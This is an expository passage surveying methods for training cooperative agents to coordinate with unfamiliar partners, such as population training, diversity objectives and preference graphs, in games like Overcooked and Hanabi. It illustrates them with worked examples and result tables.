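The methods in the previous section try to stop arbitrary conventions from forming. Another line of research accepts that strangers will have conventions, and prepares an agent by training it with many different partners. Most of this work has two stages. First, the designer trains a population of partners, π₁ to πₙ, and freezes them so that they stop learning. Then the designer trains the ego agent, the one that will meet strangers, to maximize its average score with the population:

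(1/n) [J(π, π₁) + J(π, π₂) + … + J(π, πₙ)]

Since the partners cannot change, the ego agent must do all the adapting. It usually has a memory so that it can identify what kind of partner it has during a game.

A population typically has a few dozen members, but the number of possible strategies is unlimited, so how well it covers them depends heavily on how its members differ. Researchers have built populations whose members differ in their training runs, actions, goals or best responses.

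An invented ten-step game helps to compare these definitions. At each of the first nine steps, each player can whistle or keep quiet, which doesn't affect the score. At the tenth, both players simultaneously choose the left or the right door, and they earn 1 point if they choose the same one. Suppose that one possible partner whistles every time and then goes left, another keeps quiet and goes left, and a third whistles every time and goes right. The same strategy suits both partners who go left, even though they behave differently at nine of the ten steps. The two whistlers differ only at the last step, but an agent that suits one of them scores nothing with the other. A useful definition therefore has to separate the two whistlers, but it can ignore the difference between the two who go left.

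### Different training runs

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, rely on chance to vary the partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, trains 32 Overcooked agents by self-play with different random seeds, which lead to different conventions. It saves each network before training, when the agent reaches half of its final reward, and at the end of training. These saved versions, or checkpoints, represent different levels of skill and require no extra training.

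To see which kind of variety mattered, the researchers left out the checkpoints, varied the partners' network architecture, or did both. They then paired each ego agent with a human proxy (a network that imitates recorded human play), with self-play agents it had not trained with, and with untrained networks. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game across five layouts.

| Variety among the training partners | With human proxy | With new self-play agents | With untrained agents |
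|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds and checkpoints | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Seeds only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Seeds, checkpoints and architectures | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Seeds and architectures | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Without checkpoints, the score with the human proxy fell by more than half, probably because fully trained partners rarely stand in the way or leave a job half done, so an agent trained only with experts never learns how to respond when a partner does. Some of the loss may come from the smaller pool, since dropping the checkpoints also reduced it from 96 networks to 32. The last column is a weak test of generalization, because fictitious co-play trains with untrained networks of the same kind.

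Training with different random seeds doesn't guarantee that a population will cover the conventions that matter. In the door game, if training finds the right-hand door in only 5% of runs, a population of 32 runs will miss it with probability 0.95³², or about 19%. Adding more seeds won't help if training never finds that door.

### Different actions

Trajectory diversity, which Andrei Lupu and three co-authors proposed in 2021, adds variety to the training objective. A trajectory is the complete record of a game. If pᵢ gives the probability of each trajectory when partner i plays, and p̄ is the average of these distributions over the population, the method increases the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

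JSD = (1/n) [KL(p₁ ‖ p̄) + … + KL(pₙ ‖ p̄)]

Here KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is zero when p and q are the same and grows as they differ. The published method also applies a discount over time, but the plain formula is enough to show the problem. Two partners who never produce the same trajectory have a divergence of 1 bit, the maximum for a pair. In the door game, this is true of both the two who go left and the two whistlers, so the measure gives a useless difference the same score as a decisive one. Rahman, Cui and Stone, whose method is described below, left trajectory diversity out of their comparisons because different trajectories need not make partners usefully different.

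Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, compare action probabilities in each state instead. The entropy of a strategy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), is zero if the strategy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. They start from population diversity, the average entropy of the partners plus the average KL divergence over all pairs. This is awkward to maximize because the number of pairs grows with the square of the population, and the divergence becomes infinite if one partner takes an action that another never takes.

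They therefore maximize population entropy, the entropy of the average strategy π̄:

PE(s) = H(π̄(· | s)), where π̄(a | s) = (1/n) [π₁(a | s) + … + πₙ(a | s)]

Population entropy takes less computation and cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions. It is also a lower bound on population diversity, so raising it raises the minimum possible diversity. The bound holds because population entropy equals the partners' average entropy plus their average divergence from π̄, and a partner's divergence from π̄ is at most the average of its divergences from the individual members. In training, each partner plays with a copy of itself and receives R(s, a) − α log π̄(a | s), which adds a bonus, weighted by α, for actions that are rare in the population.

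In the door game, the population entropy bonus is nine times as large for differences in whistling, which don't affect the score, as for differences in the choice of door. The two partners who go left have a population entropy of 1 bit at each of the nine whistling steps, for a total of 9 bits, while the two whistlers have a total of 1 bit. Population entropy also cannot distinguish differences between partners from randomness within each partner's behavior. Two partners who each toss a coin to choose a door have the same population entropy at that step as one who always goes left and one who always goes right.

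On the Counter Circuit layout, Zhao and colleagues raised population entropy from 0.988 with no bonus to 1.791 with a large one. With six actions the maximum is ln 6, or about 1.792, so the population's average choice was almost perfectly random. Videos of the agents showed both more varied routines and more erratic behaviour, but the entropy figure does not measure how much each contributed.

The second stage of maximum entropy training also differs from fictitious co-play in how often the ego agent meets each partner. If it meets all partners equally often, it can raise its average score by improving with the easy ones and neglecting the rest. Zhao and colleagues rank the n partners from easiest (1) to hardest (n) by the ego agent's current score with each, and choose each partner with probability proportional to its rank raised to a power β. Suppose the ego agent scores 200, 100 and 20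 with three partners. At β = 0, it meets each a third of the time. At β = 1, the probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and at β = 3, it plays 75% of its games with the hardest partner. As β grows, the goal shifts from maximising the average score towards maximising the worst-case score.

Training a population is slow. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, report that maximum entropy training could take over 15 hours for one kitchen on a single graphics card, compared with less than an hour for self-play. They replaced the population with one partner that usually copies the ego agent's current strategy but acts at random with probability ε, and they trained the ego agent to predict its partner's next action. In Overcooked, this method did as well as or better than the population methods. In the door game, however,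 such a partner would nearly always favour the ego agent's own door, so the ego agent would have no reason to learn the other. Random actions can imitate a partner's mistakes but not a different convention. If they are enough in Overcooked, the standard kitchens may require agents to tolerate mistakes more than to know other conventions, which would also fit the large effect of checkpoints.

### Different goals

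The partners described so far all try to score points as the game's rules define them. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, by Yu, Gao and colleagues, gives an example where a population of such partners leaves out an obvious kind of person. In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, the cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are a long walk away. Every partner in the fictitious co-play population learned to make only onion soup. When a test partner started a tomato soup, the ego agent added onions to the pot, which made the soup worthless.

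The remedy, hidden-utility self-play, trains pairs in which one agent maximizes the game's score and the other maximizes a hidden reward of its own:

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m

Each φₖ records whether an event has just happened, such as picking up a tomato or serving a soup, and the designer draws each weight wₖ at random from a fixed set of values. A large weight on picking up tomatoes produces a cook that favors tomatoes. After training, the designer keeps the agent with the hidden reward as a partner.

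Many random weightings lead to nearly the same behaviour, so a filter picks partners whose average event counts differ most. It starts with one partner and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the total difference. The final pool has 36 partners, half of them from maximum entropy training. Without the filter, the pool grew to 54 partners, but the ego agent did worse on two of the three layouts tested, apparently because duplicates took up training time.

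With a scripted partner that only puts tomatoes in pots, the hidden-utility agent scored 277.9 in Distant Tomato, compared with 15.6 for fictitious co-play, 20.1 for maximum entropy training and 23.3 for trajectory diversity. The advantage mostly vanished in kitchens with only onions. On Counter Circuit, for example, the hidden-utility agent scored about 107 with a human proxy in either starting position, compared with 109 and 111 for maximum entropy training. Training for hidden goals evidently helps most where a partner can reasonably have a different goal.

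Yu and colleagues prove that for any strategy that depends only on the current state, some hidden reward makes it optimal. This guarantee is weak, because a hidden reward that is always zero makes every strategy optimal. The population's coverage depends on which events the designer lists. In the door game, the method separates the two whistlers if "went left" is on the list and may miss the difference if it isn't. Similarly, two cooks who circle the Coordination Ring kitchen in opposite directions can pick up and deliver exactly the same items, so their event counts match, but a partner needs to know which way they go.

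### Different best responses

Another definition compares partners only by how well other strategies score with them, not by how they behave. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) uses a simple test based on this idea. If a fixed ego agent scores less than (1 − ε) times as much with a new partner as with an old one, the two partners must differ by more than ε. For example, if it scores 100 with the old partner and 85 with the new one, they differ by more than 0.1. An agent that goes left earns the full point with both partners who go left but with only one of the whistlers, so the test correctly separates the whistlers and not the two partners who go left.

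Methods of this type train partners for high self-play and low cross-play. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) treats them as one family. An early member was LIPO, published by Rujikorn Charakorn and two co-authors in 2023. A related method, BRDiv, comes from *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) and gives every partner a designated best response, which trains alongside it. In a simplified form, both maximize

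(sum of the self-play scores) − α × (sum of the cross-play scores)

where α sets the weight on incompatibility.

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, first describe an ideal population in terms of a coverage set, which contains at least one best response to every possible partner. A coverage set is minimum if removing any member would leave some partner without a best response. The ideal population has at least one partner for each member of the minimum coverage set, so that the ego agent practices every response it could need. In the door game, this set contains "go left" and "go right" but not whistling.

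They then show that high self-play and low cross-play can lead away from this ideal. In one of their games, two agents each walk to a corner of a grid, and their reward depends on which corners they reach:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best response to a partner at any corner is to go to the same corner, so a population of four should have one partner at each. Its self-play scores sum to 10 + 10 + 8 + 8 = 36 and its twelve cross-play scores sum to 48, for a total of 36 − 48α. A population with two partners at A and two at B has self-play scores that sum to 40 and cross-play scores that sum to 40, for a total of 40 − 40α. The second total is higher for every α ≥ 0, so the method never selects the population that covers all four corners. An ego agent that has learned only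 A and B then earns 6 with a partner at C, where it could have earned 8.

Rahman and colleagues replace the penalty with constraints. Their method, L-BRDiv, maximizes the total self-play score under two kinds of constraint. Each partner must score higher with its own best response than with any other in the set, and each best response must score higher with its own partner than with any other, both by at least a small margin τ. The four corners satisfy these constraints, since 8 is more than 6. Two partners at A violate them, because they do equally well with each other's best responses. During training, each constraint has its own weight, which rises while the constraint is violated, so the designer does not have to find a suitable α.

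L-BRDiv was the only method tested that found all four corners in this game. In a foraging task where agents collect three objects together in one of six possible orders, it found five orders in three of four runs and four in the other, more than the earlier methods. Its ego agents also did significantly better with hand-written partners in three of the four games. In the remaining game, going to different corners always earns nothing, so the older objective did not discourage any of them, and all the methods found the full set.

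These are small games, and the designer has to guess the number of partners in advance. Even complete coverage doesn't ensure that the ego agent can recognize which response it needs. If the population in the door game has a whistler who goes left and a quiet partner who goes right, the ego agent can get a perfect score by taking a whistle to mean "left". It will then fail every time with a whistler who goes right. Some variety in irrelevant behaviour is useful after all, because it prevents the ego agent from relying on accidental cues.

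### Partners that sabotage strangers

A more serious side effect of penalizing cross-play is that a partner can lower its cross-play score by recognizing strangers and playing badly on purpose, rather than by adopting a different convention. Suppose that two partners both go left in the door game, but each first checks whether the other player whistles a particular pattern. If the pattern is wrong, the partner tries to choose the opposite door from the other player. Each can score 1 in self-play and close to 0 in cross-play, so the objective counts them as being as different as two partners with different favourite doors, even though both use the same convention of going left.

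Partners like these are hard to learn from because, as Rahman and colleagues point out, the ego agent scores well only if it happens to make the same moves as the partner's intended teammate. A player choosing randomly among six actions would hit on a five-move password once in 7,776 attempts on average. Even if the ego agent learns the password, it is useless with any other partner.

*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Brandon Cui and five co-authors, 2023) addresses this problem with ADVERSITY, a method that combines the pressure for low cross-play with techniques against sabotage. It builds on off-belief learning, in which an agent interprets past moves as if a fixed strategy had made them. Such an agent cannot infer from an unusual opening that its partner is a stranger, so it cannot use the opening to decide when to sabotage. Like off-belief learning, ADVERSITY requires players to take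 turns, so it suits Hanabi but not Overcooked.

CoMeDi, which Bidipta Sarkar and two co-authors published in 2023, starts some training games from positions that mismatched pairs have reached and rewards the agent for playing well from there. The agent can then no longer take an odd position as a sign that sabotage will be rewarded. CoMeDi also trains its partners one at a time, keeping the earlier ones frozen. According to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, this makes training more stable than LIPO's approach of training all partners simultaneously.

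Rahman and colleagues object to ruling out sabotage in principle, because real teammates might do it. Their experiments avoided the issue by hiding information about the teammate from the agents, so no partner could tell who it was playing with. The objection has some force where partners may be hostile or demand a particular protocol. In ordinary cooperative tasks such as making soup, though, few people would deliberately sabotage the work because their partner started with the wrong step.

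### More diversity, worse coordination

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues tested whether the most varied population of partners produces the best ego agent in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination* (*ToM4AI 2026* workshop proceedings). They built a population with a quality-diversity algorithm, which looks for good solutions spread over a range of chosen behaviours, in this case the numbers of onions picked up, dishes picked up and ingredients put in the pot. They divided each number into ten ranges, which gave a grid of 1,000 cells. The algorithm tried 25,000 teams and kept the best one it found for each cell.

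The researchers then trained separate ego agents on this population and four others, using the same learning method, and tested each agent with unfamiliar partners on six Overcooked layouts. They measured a population's spread as the logarithm of the volume filled by its members' event counts. To measure how much an ego agent relied on knowing its partner, they swapped the partner halfway through a game for another from the training population and recorded how much lower the score was than when the partner stayed the same.

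| Training population | Variation in skill | Spread of events | Loss from swapping partners | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Maximum entropy | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| Trajectory diversity | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Quality-diversity | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

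The quality-diversity population had the widest spread of events and produced the worst ego agent. Across the five populations, the score with strangers had a rank correlation of −0.4 with spread, 0.3 with variation in skill, and 0.7 with the loss from swapping partners. Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that a good population teaches the ego agent to model its partner. The agent trained on the quality-diversity population scored higher after a swap, which suggests that it had settled on a single way of playing and ignored who its partner was.

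Five populations are too few to establish the general pattern. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.7 or more would still occur about 12% of the time. The negative correlation for spread also depends on the quality-diversity population, and among the other four it is +0.2. The quality-diversity population was also unusual because its members came from one pretrained network and differed only in the last layer. They varied little in skill, although variation in skill had mattered a great deal in fictitious co-play. The test partners were produced by a method similar to hidden-utility self-play, which may have favoured the winner.

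Still, the experiment clearly shows that more behavioural variety does not always help. It is not evidence against variety in best responses, because the researchers measured what partners did, not which strategies worked best with them. For example, cooks who pick up different numbers of onions may all have the same best response.

Designers can also vary the environment. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines a varied population with varied kitchens, and its agents did better in cross-play on the five standard layouts than agents trained with earlier methods. Its partners still differed in recognizable ways. For example, when holding an onion just below a pot on Counter Circuit, some tended to use that pot, while others tended to walk on to the left.

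### One response or several

The second stage, as much as the population, may produce an ego agent that ignores its partner. The training objective is an average over partners, and the quickest way to raise it is often a compromise that works tolerably with everyone. The agent can do better only after it has learned both several strategies and how to recognize partners from memory. Ni and colleagues argue that training tends to get stuck at the compromise, and more often with larger and more varied populations. In their signalling game with Alice and Bob, a single best response did about as well as their own method with a small pool of Alices, but fell behind as the pool grew.

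Their alternative, TBS, trains several specialists and chooses among them during play. It first groups the partners by how well they work together. The similarity of two pairs is the sum of their cross-play scores divided by the sum of their self-play scores:

s(A, B) = [J(π_A¹, π_B²) + J(π_B¹, π_A²)] / [J(π_A¹, π_A²) + J(π_B¹, π_B²)]

In the three-by-three signalling table from the first section, pairs 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0/32 = 0, and pairs 1 and 3 have a similarity of −32/32 = −1. A clustering algorithm uses these similarities to group the pairs and determine the number of groups, and each group gets its own best response.

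TBS chooses a specialist using networks that predict what the partner will do next, such as fetching an onion or delivering a dish. It has one network for each group and a general network for all groups together. The agent adds up how far each group's predictions have been from the general network's, and plays the specialist for the closest group. At the start of a game it has no evidence, so it picks a specialist at random.

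With ten training partners, TBS matched or beat a single best response on six of seven Overcooked layouts, and on all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. When Ni and colleagues increased the training population on Counter Circuit from 5 to 75 partners, both methods improved, but TBS improved more. Neither team tested whether a choice of specialists would rescue the ego agent trained on the most varied population, though this result and the quality-diversity experiment make that the obvious next test.

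*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, a method that uses one network that changes its behaviour according to the type of partner. TALENTS first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a stretch of recorded play into a short list of numbers and predicts the player's next actions from them. These numbers place each stretch of play at a point in a "latent" space, and clusters of points become partner types. The researchers can then sample points from a cluster to generate new training partners of that type. The ego agent learns an adjustment for each type, which makes some of its actions more likely and others less.

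During a game, the agent keeps a weight for each type and updates it after every partner action. If type c gave the action a probability of p_c, its weight is multiplied by p_c to the power η, where η sets the learning speed. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1, and a small share α of the total is spread equally over all K types:

new weight of c = (1 − α) × (updated weight of c) + α/K

The last step lets the agent revise its guess when the partner changes. Suppose there are two types, η = 1, and the partner keeps choosing actions to which type 1 gives a probability of 0.8 and type 2 gives 0.2. After ten actions without sharing, type 1 outweighs type 2 by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. If the partner then switches to type 2, the agent must see ten contrary actions before the two weights are equal again. With sharing at α = 0.05, the weight of type 2 never falls below 0.025,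 and three contrary actions are enough to put it ahead. When Li, Shi and colleagues swapped partners halfway through a game, the version without sharing kept its first guess and scored noticeably less in the second half.

The researchers tested TALENTS in harder kitchens with two recipes, order deadlines and food that can burn. With unfamiliar trained partners, it averaged 431 points over four layouts, while a single best response averaged 195. On a ring-shaped layout, the scores were 547 and 90. On Forced Coordination, however, the single best response scored 70 and TALENTS scored 28. Adaptation helps only if different partners call for different responses, and that layout leaves each cook only one possible role, so there is little to infer. The researchers suspect that preparing for uncooperative partners became a handicap there.

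### Partners who can adapt too

In all these methods, the ego agent learns to follow. Its training partners have fixed habits, so it never learns that a partner might switch to better ones. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) points out that real partners vary in this respect. Some cooks know only one way of working and others know several.

The ConventionPlay method builds its agents in three levels. Level 0 contains ordinary self-play agents, each with one convention. The researchers sort these agents into groups using the cross-play table. Each level 1 agent is a best response to a random selection of at least two groups, but never all of them, so it can adapt within limits. The ego agent, at level 2, trains with agents from both lower levels. To do well, it has to find out which conventions its partner can follow and lead the team to the best of them.

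Suppose a game has 20 rounds, a poor convention earns 1 point a round, a good one earns 3, and a mismatch earns nothing. An agent that always follows its partner's poor convention earns 20 points. Another agent tries the good convention for the first four rounds and returns to the poor one if its partner hasn't switched. It earns 16 points with a rigid partner, who never switches, and 16 × 3 = 48 with a partner who switches after those four rounds. Trying the good convention is better on average if more than one partner in eight would switch, since 16 × 7/8 + 48 × 1/8 = 20.

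The trained agents behaved roughly this way. In a 20-round matching game with a partner that always used the worst convention, most other agents adopted that convention within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay agents kept trying alternatives for three to six. The researchers also used a game in which two agents meet at a landmark and a manufacturing task, Task-Relay, in which they divide the work of building an object. The table gives normalized scores for the case where every convention has a different value. The ConventionPlay figures are for the version that groups partners by spectral clustering.

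| Game | Partner | Fictitious co-play | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Fixed | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Matching | Adaptive | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks | Fixed | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| Landmarks | Adaptive | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | Fixed | 38.9 | 44.7 |
| Task-Relay | Adaptive | 14.5 | 53.7 |

In the matching game with adaptive partners, a version of CoMeDi scored 48.1, higher than fictitious co-play, so ConventionPlay's lead over its strongest rival was much smaller than it appears in the table. In Task-Relay, several other methods scored below 5 with adaptive partners, because two followers can each wait indefinitely for the other to commit.

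Sriraman and colleagues report that ConventionPlay gains 10–50% with adaptive partners and loses 0–5% with fixed ones, but some losses were larger. In a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differ in value, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, while the best rival scored 81.3.

Grouping partners by convention helped even without adaptive partners. If training produces one convention far more often than the others, the ego agent gets little practice with the rest. Sampling a group first and then a partner within it raised scores by up to 40% in a deliberately lopsided matching game. However, this approach assumes that strangers are equally likely to follow any convention and that the first stage produced every convention at least once. All the test games had only a few conventions, and all the partners were programs.

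## The preference graph and cooperative incompatibility

Training that raises an agent's average score over a population can still leave it scoring poorly with difficult partners. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination*, proposed detecting this by drawing the payoff matrix as a network and finding which other strategy each strategy scores best with.

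### From a table to arrows

A game graph, which Li and colleagues also call a graphic-form game, contains the same numbers as a payoff matrix. Each node is a strategy, and the edge from i to j has the weight w(i, j), the average joint score when i plays with j. A node is usually a trained network, but in a longer article Li and colleagues also allow human players. Their Overcooked tables combine the scores from both starting positions, so w(i, j) = w(j, i).

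The preference graph keeps only one arrow from each strategy, pointing to the other strategy it scores highest with. "Prefer" is shorthand for scoring higher, since the networks don't choose their partners. The graph ignores self-play scores because trained strategies usually do best with a copy of themselves, so nearly every arrow would otherwise loop back to its own strategy.

The in-degree Iᵢ is the number of arrows that point to strategy i. With n strategies, preference centrality is

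η(i) = 1 − Iᵢ/(n − 1)

A strategy has η = 0 if it is the preferred partner of every other strategy and η = 1 if it is the preferred partner of none, so lower values are better. The general definition allows other measures of a node's importance, but Li and colleagues mainly use in-degree.

Here is an invented example with four strategies:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean with the others | Arrow points to | Arrows received | η |
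|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | 10 | 4 | 9 | 7.67 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| **2** | 10 | – | 6 | 8 | 8.00 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| **3** | 4 | 6 | – | 5 | 5.00 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **4** | 9 | 8 | 5 | – | 7.33 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Strategies 3 and 4 get the same rating, the worst possible, although strategy 4 has a far higher average score. Strategy 4 is the second-best partner for each of the other three, and strategies 1, 2 and 3 score only 1, 2 and 1 points lower with it than with their favourite partners. With strategy 3, strategies 1, 2 and 4 lose 6, 4 and 4 points. The arrows don't show the size of these losses, so strategy 4 would still have η = 1 if it scored 0 with everyone.

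η depends only on each strategy's first choice of partner, which puts generalists at a particular disadvantage. Suppose A and B score 10 together, C and D score 10 together, and any other pairing of these four scores 0. A fifth strategy scores 9 with each of them. It averages 9 and the specialists average 4.75, so it is the best choice for meeting a random member of this group. But it is no strategy's first choice, so it receives no arrows and has η = 1, while every specialist receives at least one arrow.

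### What a perfect rating guarantees

In a symmetric table, a strategy k with η = 0 always has the highest mean score with the others. For any other strategy i, the means of k and i both include the same score, the one they earn together. Each remaining strategy j has its arrow pointing to k, so w(j, k) is at least as large as w(j, i). Summing over j gives k a total at least as large as i's. The argument needs symmetry because the arrows depend on what j scores with k, while k's mean depends on what k scores with j.

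The converse is false. Strategy 2 has the highest mean in the example but an η of 1/3, and the generalist has by far the highest mean in its group with an η of 1.

A perfect rating also doesn't mean that a strategy coordinates well, because η only compares members of the population with each other. In the signalling game from the first section, pairs 1 and 3 both score higher with pair 2 than with each other, so pair 2 has η = 0. But pair 2 averages −4 with them, which is worse than bailing out in every round.

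For the same reason, a population's average η is uninformative. There are always n arrows among n strategies, so the average is 1 − 1/(n − 1) regardless of the scores. With 50 strategies it is about 0.98, whether the population coordinates perfectly or fails at everything.

The shape of the graph can be more informative. In a symmetric table, if i's arrow points to j, then j can also score w(i, j) by playing with i, so j's favourite partner must give it at least that score. If there are no ties, the scores therefore rise along a path of arrows until it reaches two strategies that prefer each other. In the four-strategy example, every path ends at strategies 1 and 2. Among the specialists, one cluster forms around A and B and another around C and D. Separate clusters may indicate separate conventions, which a researcher can check by looking up the scores between the clusters.

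### Ties, near-copies and missing strategies

A strategy's rating depends on the other strategies being compared, so adding or removing one of them can change the rating completely. If we remove strategy 2 from the four-strategy example, strategies 1 and 3 both do best with strategy 4. Strategy 4's η then drops from 1 to 0, the best possible value, although its own scores have not changed.

Near-copies cause a similar problem. Suppose that strategies 1, 2 and 4 each score 11 in self-play, and add a fifth strategy that is almost the same as strategy 2. It scores 0.1 more with strategy 3, 0.1 less with strategies 1 and 4, and 11 with strategy 2. Alternatively, add a near-copy of strategy 4 that scores 11 with strategy 4 and 0.1 less than it does with everyone else. The values of η become:

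| Population | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | – |
| With a near-copy of 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| With a near-copy of 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The near-copy of strategy 2 splits strategy 2's votes, because strategy 1 still points to the original but strategy 3 now points to the copy. Near-copies also point to each other, because they score about as well together as each does in self-play, so self-play scores affect a graph that was supposed to exclude them. Strategy 1 loses the most in both cases, even though its scores with the original strategies have not changed. This matters in practice because strategies saved at successive points of one training run are often near-copies.

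Measurement error can also change where an arrow points. Strategy 1 scores 10 with strategy 2 and 9 with strategy 4. If each measured average had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point, strategy 1's arrow would point to strategy 4 about 24% of the time.

Exact ties are also common when researchers play only a few games per pair, because Overcooked scores come in steps of 20 points. The definition keeps the arrow with the highest weight but has no rule for choosing between equal ones. A typical function for finding a maximum returns the first of several equal entries, which would be the oldest strategy in a table ordered by age. Keeping all the tied arrows avoids this bias, but several strategies could then have η = 0.

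### Cooperative incompatibility

Li and colleagues use the term "cooperative incompatibility" in two senses. In the general sense, it means that an agent or a person fails to coordinate with certain partners, as when the Overcooked agent from the previous section put onions into its partner's tomato soup.

The narrower sense applies to training methods that add strategies to a population one at a time. Incompatibility occurs at step t if the new strategy has η above 0, which means at least one existing strategy still does better with an older partner. The calculation for each step includes only the strategies that existed by then.

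Suppose the four strategies in the example arrived in numerical order. Strategy 2 passes the test automatically, since strategy 1 has no other partner to prefer. Strategy 3 averages 5 with the first two and has η = 1. Strategy 4 does better, averaging 7.33 with the first three, but also has η = 1. Li and colleagues use a similar four-strategy illustration, in which the mean rises but no strategy prefers either of the last two. In their ideal case, every new strategy immediately becomes the favourite of all the others.

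The test is strict. In a population of 50, a newcomer preferred by 48 of the other 49 has an η of about 0.02 and still counts as incompatible. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reaching η = 0 may be impossible, so their training method, described in the next section, accepts a newcomer that ranks among the most preferred.

### Maximum entropy training under this test

Li and colleagues applied the test to maximum entropy population training, which rewards partners for actions that are rare in the population. In Overcooked, they paired the strategies it produced during training and calculated η for each stage. The mean reward rose throughout, but after a certain amount of training, many strategies scored higher with some of the earlier strategies than with the new ones.

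This shows that the average can rise even when new strategies fail to be better partners for the existing ones. It is less clear how serious the failure was, because η is the same whether the older partner is better by one soup or by ten. A new strategy could also have been a good second choice for everyone, like strategy 4. Some of the preference for older strategies could also reflect similarity, since a strategy tends to work well with others from its own stage of training.

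The analysis also doesn't show which part of the method is responsible. Maximum entropy training already makes its agent practise more often with partners it scores badly with, which should work against neglecting them. *PopGen* (2026) still selects training partners this way, although its partners are executable programs instead of neural networks.

Every strategy in the table comes from the training run, so the table doesn't show whether incompatibility during training harms coordination with strangers. In the lever game from the second section, suppose that three strategies all pull the same one of the nine levers worth 1. A newcomer that also pulls it gets the best possible score with all of them, but scores 0 with a stranger trained by other-play. A newcomer that pulls the 0.9 lever instead scores 0 with the whole population and has η = 1, but it is the only one that can coordinate with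 that stranger.

There is some evidence that the method generalizes reasonably well despite its incompatibility. Hedayatian and colleagues compared five training populations, and the agent trained with maximum entropy partners had the second-best score with strangers. They didn't measure η in this comparison, so the results don't show whether a lower η would have helped. Finding out would require training agents in runs that differ in η but little else, then testing them with partners from outside the population.

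### The response graph and α-Rank

In game theory, "preference graph" usually means a different graph from that of Li and colleagues. In *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025), each node is a strategy profile, which assigns one strategy to every player. An arrow connects two profiles that differ in one player's strategy and points to the profile where that player scores more. With two players and four strategies, this graph has 16 nodes instead of four. Other researchers call it the response graph, which avoids confusion between the two.

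Each arrow in the response graph represents a profitable deviation, in which one player gains by switching strategy while the partner's strategy stays the same. A profile that no arrow leaves is an equilibrium. When players share one reward, every arrow raises the joint score, so a path cannot return to its starting point unless there are ties. *The graph structure of two-player games* (2022) covers a wider class of games with this property and shows that all paths in them lead to single profiles that are equilibria. If two players choose between two equally good conventions, the response graph has two such end points. The graph can therefore identify the conventions but not which one a stranger follows.

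For the four-strategy example, this graph also needs the self-play scores. If these are 11 for strategies 1, 2 and 4, as before, and 12 for strategy 3, the equilibria are the four self-play pairs. Without self-play, the only equilibrium would be strategies 1 and 2 together, in either order, which is also the pair that prefer each other in Li and colleagues' graph.

In *α-Rank*, Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) developed a rating based on the response graph and tested it on agents for games such as Go, poker and simulated football. The method models a population of m players for each seat. All members of a population use the same strategy until a rare mutant appears with a different one. The mutant's strategy then either spreads to the whole population or dies out. It is more likely to spread if its payoff is higher, and the parameter α sets how much the payoff matters. A profile's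 rating is the long-run share of time that the populations spend in it.

In a shared-reward game, the takeover probabilities that Omidshafiei and colleagues give imply that a change that raises the joint score by d points is e^(α(m − 1)d) times as likely as the reverse change. The share of time at profile (i, j) is therefore proportional to e^(α(m − 1)w(i, j)). With α = 0.1 and m = 50, the values in their illustrations, every extra point multiplies the share by about 134. In the example, strategy 3 in both seats has the highest score in the table, 12, so the populations would spend about 98% of the time there, even though strategy 3 is the worst partner for each of the other strategies.

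Single-population α-Rank fails differently. It compares what a mutant and an established player each earn when they play together. With a shared reward these amounts are always equal, so every strategy gets the same rating.

Response graphs also discard magnitudes, which can make their predictions wrong. *What preferences can - and cannot - predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) studies a family of learning rules in which players respond to their accumulated payoffs. It gives a three-player game with a set of profiles that no arrow leaves, so the players have no incentive to move away from the set, but learning that starts very close to it still drifts away. Predicting this drift requires the actual payoffs as well as the direction of the arrows.

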